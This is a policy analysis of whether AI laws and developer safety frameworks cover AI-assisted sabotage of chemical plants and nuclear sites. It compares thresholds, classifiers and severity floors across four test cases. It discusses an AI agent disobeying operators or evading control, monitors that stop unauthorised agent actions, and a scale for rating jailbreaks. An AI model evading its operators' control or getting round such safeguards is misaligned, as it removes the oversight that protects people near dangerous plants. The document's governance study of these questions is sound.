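After a chemical release, the Code's reporting rules apply whether or not anyone calls the chemical a weapon. If a model's involvement, direct or indirect, led to a death, the developer must report it within ten days of learning of that involvement. For a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. The developer may also have to reassess its framework after a serious incident or near miss, so a release at one plant might lead to a new tier.

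### California: between the clauses

SB 53, the California law that prompted Anthropic's compliance framework, has a narrower definition. The California Legislature, in *California SB 53* (2025), defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

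- (A) gives "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of any CBRN weapon;
- (B) acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- (C) evades the control of its developer or user.

For sabotage, the main obstacle is the wording of the clauses rather than the size of the harm. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, and a toxic cloud can injure far more people than it kills.

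In case 1, human attackers use a model to help them break into a chemical plant. Clause B does not apply if they direct the model and check its work, because that is meaningful human supervision. Clause C does not apply because the model is doing what its user wants. That leaves clause A, which requires a weapon. The Legislature did not define "weapon", and the clause has no equivalent of the European "materials". The verdict is undetermined because clause A covers the attack only if "weapon" is read widely.

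The amount of supervision can therefore matter more than the harm. If the same attackers gave an AI agent the name of the plant and left it to work unsupervised, clause B would cover the attack, even with the same gas and the same victims, and nobody would need to decide whether chlorine is a weapon.

The remote attack on a nuclear site is undetermined for the same reason, with "radiological weapon" as the disputed term. Case 3 is also undetermined, and clause B is even less likely to apply to it because a person does the damage by hand. But in one respect, case 3 is easier to cover under SB 53 than under Anthropic's threshold. "Expert-level" in SB 53 describes the quality of the help, not the recipient's background, so it does not matter that an insider already knows the plant well.

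There is some evidence for a wide reading of "weapon". Section 11417 of California's Penal Code, part of an anti-terrorism law, defines weapons of mass destruction to include the intentional release of industrial agents as a weapon. SB 53's definition does not refer to that section, but a court deciding what a chemical weapon is under California law might well consult it. The Legislature's findings in SB 53 also mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a possible source of catastrophe, without limiting it to hacking by unsupervised models. Findings can help a court interpret an unclear word, but they do not add a fourth clause to the definition.

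SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion probably does not affect the test cases, which assume that the model's help goes beyond manuals and search engines. It could matter a good deal in real cases, because engineers publish a lot about how plants fail so that others can prevent it, and a developer could argue that its model only repeated this literature. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the exclusion among amendments to the bill, along with one that merged a separate term, "dangerous capabilities", into the definition of catastrophic risk.

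Whether case 4 is covered depends on why the agent released the gas. An agent that acts against its instructions has evaded its user's control, so clause C covers it. If nobody was supervising the agent, clause B probably does too. An agent that misreads a sensor has not evaded anyone's control, and the same mistake by a human operator would not be murder or assault. Such an error is not covered, even though the findings say catastrophic risks can come from "malfunctions" as well as malicious use. The European definition does include accidents.

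### What California's definition requires

SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds, as the Code does. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not require a threshold for every clause in the definition of catastrophic risk, or for every way a clause might be met.

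Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the broader criticism that the law defines catastrophic risks without requiring developers to mitigate them. SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, but it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives the frameworks' wording legal force. A company that promised safeguards for any model able to help with a toxic release would have to provide them, but SB 53 would not require them from a company whose thresholds cover only weapon-making.

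The gap in the definition also affects incident reports. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The term includes harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as injuries or deaths that result when a developer loses control of a model or when someone steals or tampers with its weights. Suppose human attackers used a model to sabotage a plant and killed sixty people. If a released industrial chemical is not a weapon, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the attack. The European Code would require a report because of the deaths alone.

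By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment replaced the act's original definition of harm with California's definition of "catastrophic risk", according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) by the law firm Cooley.

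The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly identical to California's, so the four verdicts are the same. But New York courts have no reason to follow California's Penal Code when they interpret "weapon", so they could reach different answers from California courts.

The two laws differ more in how they work. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A company that breaks its own framework can face a New York penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state will also have an office in its Department of Financial Services that must report every year from 2028 and recommend any changes to the act. Its recommendations, unlike those from California's review, can cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

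### The federal proposals

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a definition that would narrow the gap between California's clauses. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's structure but adds a "cyber weapon" to the list in clause A. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises the clause as covering help with "developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon".

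With this addition, supervision matters less. If a model helps human attackers write malicious software to take over a plant's controllers, that software is a cyber weapon in any ordinary sense, and the bill covers the attack whether or not chlorine is a weapon. The same applies to a nuclear site. But the bill does not define "cyber weapon". Attackers who got in with stolen passwords and then used the plant's own software might not have used a weapon, so it is unclear whether the bill covers that version of cases 1 and 2.

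The new term does not help with Case 3, which still depends on what counts as a chemical weapon. A federal court would have a precedent on that question in *Bond v. United States* (2014). The federal crime of using a chemical weapon follows the wide definition in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on another woman's mailbox and door handles. It did so partly because people would not ordinarily call this using a chemical weapon. A cloud of chlorine over a town is much closer to the ordinary meaning, so *Bond* does not rule out a wide reading of the FRONTIER Act.

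The July bill also replaces the phrase "expert-level" with a test of whether the model's assistance is "not publicly available". This would suit sabotage slightly better, because a saboteur might need only modest advice about one plant. The results for case 4 are the same as under SB 53, except that the bill counts any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt.

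The larger change is that people outside the developers could influence the thresholds. Developers would still choose their own, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the largest developers would have to be assessed by independent organisations that the government licenses. The Under Secretary could perhaps require a threshold for releases from plants, and a licensed assessor could point out that a developer had none, whereas California's law gives nobody an equivalent power.

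*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation programme for advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before a model's release. Under any of them, the choice of tests could matter as much as the statutory definition. None would override stronger state laws, so the definitions in California and New York would still matter.

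### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic has proposed a law that would require less chemical testing than its own voluntary policy does. The *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, has four risk categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could accelerate the other three. It does not include chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons as risk categories.

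Anthropic's proposal again combines a broad definition with narrower duties. It recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, whose definition includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But its main duties, to test models, publish risk reports and hire independent evaluators, apply only to the four categories, so a developer could comply without testing any chemical or nuclear capability.

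The two remote attacks would still come under offensive cyber operations, and a disobedient agent would come under loss of control. An insider who gets advice from a model and damages a plant by hand would fit none of the categories. A broad reading of "weapon" could cover this case under the state laws, but not here, because the only weapons in the list are biological.

Anthropic says it chose risks that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and that the list may need to change. A chlorine release is severe for people nearby, but Anthropic could reasonably say that it is not hard to reverse, because the danger passes when the gas disperses. That argument is weaker for a nuclear site, where contamination can last for decades.

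Anthropic later sent lawmakers a draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

The table shows how each definition or list of categories applies to the test cases. The row for the European Code leaves out its cyber category.

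| Passage | Deciding words | Case 1: remote attack, chemical plant | Case 2: remote attack, nuclear site | Case 3: advised insider or intruder | Case 4: AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, CBRN definition | "attacks or accidents"; "weapons or materials" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | "creation or release"; "no meaningful human oversight" | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Error: not covered. Disobedience: covered |
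| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | "cyber weapon" | With malicious software: covered. Otherwise: undetermined | With malicious software: covered. Otherwise: undetermined | Undetermined | Error: not covered. Disobedience: covered |
| Anthropic's proposal, risk categories | "biological weapons"; "offensive cyber operations" | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Error: not covered. Disobedience: covered |

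Only the European text clearly covers the insider or an honest mistake by an agent. Even there, the developer decides what its tiers measure.

### Government institutes

Government institutes test AI models themselves, so they could examine sabotage even if developers and legislators do not ask them to. But their public descriptions of chemical risk are mostly about weapons.

When the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it described the institute's work on chemical and biological risks as studying how people could use AI to develop weapons. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, treats chemistry and biology as a single field and concentrates on laboratory skills that a saboteur does not need, such as writing protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The institute tests AI's cyberattack abilities separately.

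In June 2025 the US Commerce Department similarly told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would have CAISI license private organisations to assess four risks: cybersecurity, biosecurity, "CBRN uplift" and loss of control. The term "uplift" does not specify what the model helps someone do, so an assessor could include help with a deliberate release, though probably not an accident.

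In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, set up a taskforce with a broader remit. It brought together federal agencies to test AI models for national security risks in areas including radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, and critical infrastructure. "Security" is a wider term than "weapons", and nuclear security work routinely deals with sabotage. A test involving a power station or a chemical plant would easily have fitted the remit, but was not required.

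The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts with the backing of many governments, discusses biological and chemical weapons together and has separate sections on cyberattacks and on the reliability of AI systems. A remote attack on a plant could fall under cyberattacks, and an AI agent's mistake under reliability. Sabotage by an insider who follows a model's advice has no obvious place in the report unless the release it causes counts as a chemical weapon.

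These remits and headings neither mention nor exclude a release from a plant that already holds the material. Institutes keep many of their chemical and nuclear tests confidential because the questions could help an attacker. A government tester may therefore already have a scenario about a chlorine store or a spent-fuel pool, and a developer could learn of it before the public does.

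## The view that the cyber category already covers it

A remote attack on a chemical plant is a cyberattack, whatever the plant holds. OpenAI, Google and Meta all have thresholds for help with cyberattacks. One could argue that if those thresholds cover the attack, the gap in the chemical thresholds does no harm, and the companies don't need to settle what "chemical weapon" means or write anything new about sabotage.

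### The case for one category

This argument works best for the remote attacks on a chemical plant (case 1) and a nuclear site (case 2). In both, the attackers have to get into a network, move through it unnoticed and take over the computers that run the process. Much of that work is the same at a chlorine store and a power station, so a developer can measure a model's hacking ability once instead of testing it again for every substance a plant might release.

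Cyber thresholds also avoid some of the problems with chemical and nuclear ones, such as having to decide whether a tank of chlorine is a weapon. They apply equally to remote attacks on nuclear sites and chemical plants, which matters at OpenAI and Meta because neither has a nuclear or radiological threshold. Google's cyber level also covers help to attackers of any kind, including states, which its CBRN level does not.

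Listing sabotage under a second category would also have drawbacks. Two teams might test the same attack against different thresholds, so that a model counted as dangerous in one category and acceptable in the other. Specialists in chemical weapons may know little about breaking into networks. Testing time before a release is short, and a company might learn more from one thorough cyber evaluation than from two hurried ones.

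This view assumes that the cyber thresholds include physical harm and that they apply to any model that would significantly help a saboteur.

### What the cyber thresholds say

Meta comes closest to describing the danger. Its first cyber outcome, Cyber 1, is that a model substantially lowers the barrier to, or the cost of, a cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". In the threat scenario, attackers compromise an "environment" whose security is typical for its class. A plant's control network is an environment in any ordinary sense, so Cyber 1 covers both remote attacks. Because the scenario specifies typical security, an attack on a poorly defended water works still counts if most small water works are poorly defended. But Meta's examples of what the attackers might want are a ransom or a company's intellectual property, which suggests that Meta was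 thinking more of offices than of factories.

Cyber 2 covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws, called zero-days, in popular software, if expert teams would need a month or more to find them. For one of its tests, Meta defines "popular" by the possible consequences, which must include widespread casualties or significant financial loss. The software in a widely used safety controller could therefore qualify, although few people have heard of it. Meta's remaining cyber outcome, Cyber 3, covers fraud and scams.

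A model reaches Google's cyber level if it gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". This wording specifies the scale of harm but not the kind of target, so an attack that released gas over a town would count if the harm were large enough. The level therefore covers cases 1 and 2. Unlike the CBRN level, which depends on unpublished reference scenarios, the cyber level does not mention any in its wording. Google says, however, that it has developed scenarios for each of its risk areas.

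OpenAI bases its three tiers for cyber offence mainly on how hard an attack is:

- **Tier 1:** the model offers no more than public resources do, or it may give "material technical assistance" to attackers who use known methods.
- **Tier 2:** the model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.
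- **Tier 3:** the model can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out what happens when a model reaches them. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. At Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that are strong enough. The framework mentions "industrial systems" where it explains why Critical capabilities are dangerous, but not in the threshold itself. (Its chemical threshold has the same wording as OpenAI's tier for novices, so it leaves the earlier verdicts on cases 1 and 3 open.)

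Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, but the company's descriptions of it do not include the wording of its tiers.

None of these thresholds covers sabotage by hand (case 3). They also don't cover case 4, because an AI agent that already runs the plant doesn't need to break in.

| Passage | Deciding words | Cases 1 and 2: remote attacks | Case 3: advised insider or intruder | Case 4: AI agent |
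|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Cyber 1 | "large-scale casualties" | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Google, cyber level | "high impact cyber attacks" | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI, tiers 2 and 3 | "reasonably hardened targets" | Automated attack on a well-defended plant: covered. Known methods against a weak one: not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

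The cyber thresholds cover the remote attacks much better than the chemical and nuclear thresholds do. Meta and Google each have one that covers both attacks.

### Safeguards that go beyond the thresholds

A developer can also block help with sabotage without having a threshold for it, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. The company has published a list of what the model's cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses and benign uses. Dual uses are activities that both attackers and defenders carry out.

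Anthropic prohibits "cyber-physical sabotage", which it defines as "manipulating physical processes" by digital means. Its examples are power, water, oil and gas, transport and medical devices. Chemical manufacturing is not listed, but a water works with a chlorine store falls under water, and a nuclear power station falls under power. The prohibition applies no matter how easy the break-in is or how few people it would hurt, so it fits cases 1 and 2 better than any of the thresholds in the table.

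Security assessments of industrial control systems and safety instrumented systems are high-risk dual uses. Plants commission them to find their own weaknesses, but the results would be just as useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends to block these assessments until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". For now, Fable 5 will probably refuse this work even for a water company's own security staff, although Anthropic counts patching, incident response and disaster planning as benign. The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

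Other developers have more general rules. Meta tests whether its models consistently refuse requests for "high risk dual-use cyber capabilities" or answer them safely, and may make such capabilities available to trusted customers. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy bans compromising "the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system", which would ordinarily include a plant's control computers. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits security professionals with special access from creating malware or doing "destructive or unauthorized testing". An attack on a plant would break these rules, but they include no instruction for the people who build classifiers to look for one. Google's framework lists types of safeguard, such as monitoring and user verification, rather than particular requests to refuse.

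Those who think the cyber category is enough can fairly cite Fable 5. Anthropic's cybersecurity staff evidently considered industrial sabotage and wrote a rule against it without prompting from the chemical category.

Such rules are easy to change. Anthropic says its classifiers may change in response to feedback, and the list applies to one model. A company could drop the rule on industrial systems without amending its safety framework. California's SB 53 holds large developers to the frameworks they publish, but it is not clear that the law would prevent this.

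Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) also gives little weight to physical harm. The scale has four measures: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. Consequences matter only for the top score for added ability. A jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability is in a safety controller used at hundreds of plants. Anthropic can raise the final rating if the scale underestimates the risk, but someone would first have to recognise what the controller does.

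### Difficulty is not the same as damage

Meta's threshold refers to casualties, but its tests measure hacking ability. Testing starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a single machine or solve a self-contained puzzle. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each. If the success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the model poses moderate risk or less and does not require more realistic tests. A model that does better gets a provisional "high" rating, and Meta will not deploy it in that form until harder tests are complete. A complete attack on a corporate-scale network that sets off no alarms, for example, would confirm the rating. None of Meta's published examples involves industrial equipment.

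A defender of the cyber category could reply that network intrusion is the right thing to test. Developers can't safely test whether a model would cause a real toxic release, but they can test whether it can get into a well-defended network and, if it can, assume the worst about what would happen next. A model that took over such a network would cross the threshold even if it knew no chemical engineering.

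That is a good answer for models that are strong at hacking, but not for a model that is mediocre at hacking and very good at explaining how a plant works, because Meta may clear that model at the puzzle stage. Meta's harder tests include whether a model can automate any step that threat modelling has identified as a bottleneck for attackers. Meta's experts could decide that knowledge of the process is such a step, but Meta would still only be required to run that test on models that had done well on the puzzles.

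Relying on the cyber category can also raise the amount of harm needed to cross a threshold. Google has a lower "tracked" level for CBRN attacks but not for cyberattacks. A chemical release that did significant but not severe harm might therefore reach the tracked level if it were classed as a chemical attack, but would reach no threshold if it were classed as a cyberattack. Google says it may add tracked levels for other risks, which could remove this difference.

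OpenAI's two frameworks have a similar problem. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer governance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. The cyber thresholds are nearly the same in both, so the newer framework relies on thresholds written for much larger disasters.

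### Weakly defended plants

A small group with a stolen password for a poorly defended plant might get in but not understand what it finds there until a model explains it. That help could be decisive even if the model never broke into anything difficult. Under OpenAI's tiers, material help to attackers who use known methods belongs in tier 1, the lowest. Even OpenAI's broad definition of cyber offence refers to "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, and logging in with a stolen password is not sophisticated.

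The obvious reply is that if anyone with a search engine can already get into a plant and attack it, a model adds nothing, and the remedy is for the owner to fix the plant's security, not to set a threshold for models. Meta and OpenAI both build this idea into their frameworks by focusing on "net new" harm, which people could not bring about in the same way with existing tools.

The reply is convincing about the break-in, but an attacker who has reached the control system must still get past safety systems, relief valves and containment walls to cause a release. That takes knowledge that hackers often lack. If a model supplies it, the model can enable a release that the attacker could not otherwise have caused, even if the attacker could have broken in without help. How often a model could supply this knowledge is an empirical question, and tests of network intrusion do not measure it.

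A more practical reply is that the best models have already crossed the cyber thresholds, so the safeguards apply regardless of which targets the thresholds describe. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in September 2026 it found that a later model, Astra, meets the Critical threshold. For these models, nobody needs to show that a poorly defended plant counts as a hardened target before OpenAI adds protections.

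This reduces the problem considerably at OpenAI, but the threshold's wording also affects the safeguards' stated aim. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards must stop malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in "hardened critical systems" or carrying out complete attacks on "hardened targets". Astra should still refuse to help attack a poorly protected plant, because the Cyber Abuse Policy has no exception for easy targets. But a team that tested the safeguards only against the stated aim could leave such plants out of its tests.

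Google recommends a fairly modest level of security for the weights of a model that reaches its cyber threshold, partly because automated defences and changes in behaviour could limit the damage if someone stole the model. That assumption is reasonable for a web browser, which can update itself overnight, but it fits plants poorly because industrial controllers often stay in service for decades and operators may have to shut down the process to update them.

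### Sabotage without hacking

An insider who opens a valve by hand has not carried out a cyberattack. The cyber category therefore does not cover case 3, so the complaint that a second listing would be duplication does not apply to it.

The boundary is less clear when the insider uses a computer. An operator with a valid password who deliberately enters dangerous settings has not broken in, and it is unclear whether Meta's scenario of compromising an environment covers this. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 does cover it, because the operator is manipulating a physical process by digital means. The rule would not apply if the same operator turned a wheel on the tank by hand, even if the same gas harmed the same people.

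Supporters of the cyber view can accept this and say that ordinary safety training should deal with the insider. A developer doesn't need a special threshold to teach a model not to help people plan a massacre. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles requests for help with planning violent attacks more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that the improvement extends to conversations where the danger comes from context rather than an explicit request. Astra would probably refuse an insider who told it what he intended, but it might not refuse one who described the job as maintenance, and a cyber threshold would give OpenAI no reason to measure how much he could learn.

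The cyber category covers slightly more of case 4 than the table shows. OpenAI treats a model with Critical cyber skills as dangerous even without a malicious user, because the model could cause harm by acting outside its instructions. It therefore added monitors to Astra that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop unauthorised activity. OpenAI applies this monitoring wherever outside users run Astra with tools, which would include an agent that operates a plant. A monitor might stop an agent that disobeyed its operators, but it would be much less likely to stop one that misread a pressure sensor and adjusted a valve in response, because that agent would still be doing what its operators authorised.

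### Questions about the process

Even in a remote attack, much of what the attackers need to know has nothing to do with computers. They might ask how a reaction behaves when it overheats, what an alarm means or how quickly a gas spreads. Chemical engineers and students ask the same questions every day. If the user never mentions a network, the questions contain little that a classifier trained to detect hacking could recognize.

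The best defence of the cyber category is that an attack takes several steps, and a safeguard only has to block one of them. If the model refuses to help with the intrusion, the attackers cannot use its explanation of the chemistry, however good it is. Refusing to help with intrusion also disrupts legitimate work much less than refusing to help with chemistry, which would frustrate a great many engineers to stop very few saboteurs.

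This view holds if the attackers depend on the model for the intrusion, but some will not. A skilled hacking group may be able to break into a plant's systems without help and lack only a process engineer's knowledge. The model would then help only with the part of the attack that cyber safeguards do not cover, and every question the group asks could look innocent.

Developers can partly deal with this by looking at more than one message at a time. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards are better at taking account of earlier conversations, and that it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. A user who asked about breaking into controllers on Monday and about chlorine on Tuesday might therefore attract attention. But if a group did its hacking without the model, or with another company's model, OpenAI would see only the chlorine questions.

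A developer could keep everything in the cyber category and still close most of this gap for remote attacks. It would have to give testers access to a simulated plant's network and measure how much closer they came to causing a release with the model's help than without it. The test would need process engineers as well as hackers. A model that did badly on Meta's puzzles could still do well on it.

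## The view that it does not belong among catastrophic risks

A developer could accept that its chemical and cyber thresholds miss some kinds of sabotage and still see no reason to change them, because safety frameworks are deliberately short. Anthropic wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to stay focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most", and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and separate compliance documents. On this view, a leak from a single plant is serious but should be handled outside the framework.

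The reasons developers and METR give for narrow categories mostly concern nuclear and radiological weapons. Only some of them also apply to a sabotaged plant.

### Why nuclear and radiological risks get less attention

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI explains why it builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It says that making a working nuclear weapon takes a lot of expertise and classified information, as well as fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. It adds that secrecy and legal controls prevent anyone from fully studying nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

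METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the perspective of an imaginary developer, leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of its CBRN tier. It excludes nuclear weapons because nuclear material is extremely difficult to acquire, "a bottleneck that frontier AI models could not overcome". It excludes radiological weapons because METR expects them to kill relatively few people even if an attack succeeds. The only source for the claim about radiological weapons is the Wikipedia article on dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives. METR says the example does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, but smaller companies may well copy it, since METR released it for anyone to use.

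OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework puts nuclear and radiological capabilities in a "Research Category". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, capabilities in this category could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for the closer tracking that biological, chemical and cyber capabilities get. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi attacked much of the framework but accepted this classification, because priorities matter and biological risk is by far the largest of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

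These reasons may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thinks its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building.

### What stands in a saboteur's way

The logic of METR's argument about nuclear material is sound. If an attacker has to complete every step and a model cannot help with one of them, its help with the others makes little difference. But the bottleneck that justifies leaving out nuclear weapons is acquiring the material, and saboteurs do not face it, because a nuclear power station already has its fuel and a waterworks already has its chlorine.

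Most of the barriers OpenAI cites also don't apply to sabotage. A saboteur needs no fissile material of their own, no specialised bomb-making equipment and no ballistics. Secrecy still protects nuclear sites to some extent, because US rules restrict access to the details of their security plans. It protects chemical plants much less, because engineers openly discuss how they fail. A developer also doesn't need a security clearance to study how a chlorine store could fail, so OpenAI's point about classified research doesn't justify leaving chemical plants unstudied.

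But the plant has barriers of its own, and METR's argument depends on whether any of them is also a bottleneck that a model could not overcome.

Site security comes closest for outsiders on foot, because a model can't get them past a guard or through a background check. But an insider (case 3) has already passed these checks, and a remote attacker (cases 1 and 2) doesn't face them.

Safety systems are a weaker candidate. They are designed to cope with equipment faults and operators' mistakes, and someone who understands them may be able to cause trouble that their designers did not expect. A model might supply that understanding, although how much current models supply is a separate question.

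Containment is the best candidate, at least for nuclear power. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted, but the containment building held and very little radiation reached the public. The reactor at Chernobyl had no containment building of that kind. Where a reactor does have one, advice from an AI model cannot make its concrete walls thinner.

Chemical plants rarely enclose their tanks in a sealed building. They rely more on the tank itself, on valves and alarms, and on equipment that neutralises or burns off escaping gas, all of which need maintenance. At Bhopal, several of these protections were switched off or out of order on the night of the leak. A developer could reasonably argue that a modern reactor's containment replaces the barrier METR had in mind, but that argument is much harder to make about a poorly maintained chemical plant, and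 there are far more chemical plants than reactors.

### How much harm counts

METR's other reason is severity, since it expects a dirty bomb to kill few people. But a dirty bomb contains only as much radioactive material as someone could steal and carry, and a reactor contains vastly more, so that estimate is weak evidence about how many people sabotage of a reactor would kill. Past accidents are a better guide to what a plant can release.

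The best-known chemical case is Bhopal, where toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in December 1984. The state government attributed 3,787 deaths to the gas, and other estimates are much higher. The Indian government has counted more than half a million injuries. Union Carbide paid a $470 million settlement in 1989.

The Chernobyl accident killed about 30 people within a few months in 1986. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people could eventually die from the radiation. The Forum put the accident's cost at hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades.

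At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, and the Japanese government has attributed one later death, from lung cancer, to radiation. The evacuation did far more harm. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture have linked more than 2,000 deaths to the upheaval after the disaster, though some of those people had fled the earthquake and tsunami rather than the reactors. In 2016 the government estimated the cost of compensation, decontamination and decommissioning at 21.5 trillion yen, nearly $190 billion at the time.

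Most releases are much smaller. In 2005 a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, hit a parked train and punctured a tank car of chlorine. The US National Transportation Safety Board counted nine deaths from the gas, 75 people admitted to hospital and about $7 million in damage. Although this was a rail accident, some plants also store their chlorine in tank cars.

The table compares these accidents with five severity floors. It considers only size, because some of the floors apply only to weapons.

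| Floor | Bhopal | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Graniteville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Above | Above | Above, on cost | Probably above, on injuries |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses | Above | Above, on cost | Above, on cost | Below |
| METR, example framework: more than 100 deaths | Above | Above only if later cancers count | Above only if evacuation deaths count | Below |
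| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Above | Above, on cost | Borderline, on cost | Below |
| Anthropic, novel weapons: comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Below | Below | Below | Below |

The chemical accidents mainly killed and injured people, while the nuclear accidents mainly caused financial losses. A threshold based only on deaths, like METR's, can therefore exclude a nuclear disaster that displaces a hundred thousand people and costs as much as a small war. Whether METR's reason for leaving out radiological weapons also applies to a power station depends largely on whether financial losses count as harm.

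OpenAI's governance framework and SB 53, the California law it is meant to satisfy, treat Graniteville differently. SB 53 counts serious injuries, and the 75 hospital admissions probably include more than 50 of them. OpenAI's headline figure covers only deaths. OpenAI says its term "systemic" risk includes catastrophic risks as California defines them, so the injuries may also count under its framework. But a team that worked from the headline figure would dismiss an accident that the law might treat as catastrophic.

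No industrial accident has come near the threshold set by Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19, which has killed millions of people. The company's lower threshold, for known weapons, requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages" but gives no number. Even so, Anthropic's general definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, would probably exclude another disaster like Bhopal.

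None of this shows how likely sabotage is to cause a disaster. The three largest accidents show how much harm the material can do after the barriers have failed, but a saboteur would first have to make them fail. Those accidents were also exceptional, since thousands of other plants have held similar material for decades without a comparable one. Bhopal is not clear evidence either, because its cause is disputed. Union Carbide has long maintained that an employee caused the leak deliberately, but in 2010 an Indian court convicted former managers of its Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence.

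### Why not leave it to the biologists?

Supporters of this view can accept that a few plants could cause a disaster above some frameworks' floors and still argue that other risks deserve more attention. A pathogen can spread from person to person across the world, whereas a chlorine cloud disperses. OpenAI set the floor in its Preparedness Framework high so that the most severe risks would get "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and says its other safeguards deal with many smaller harms.

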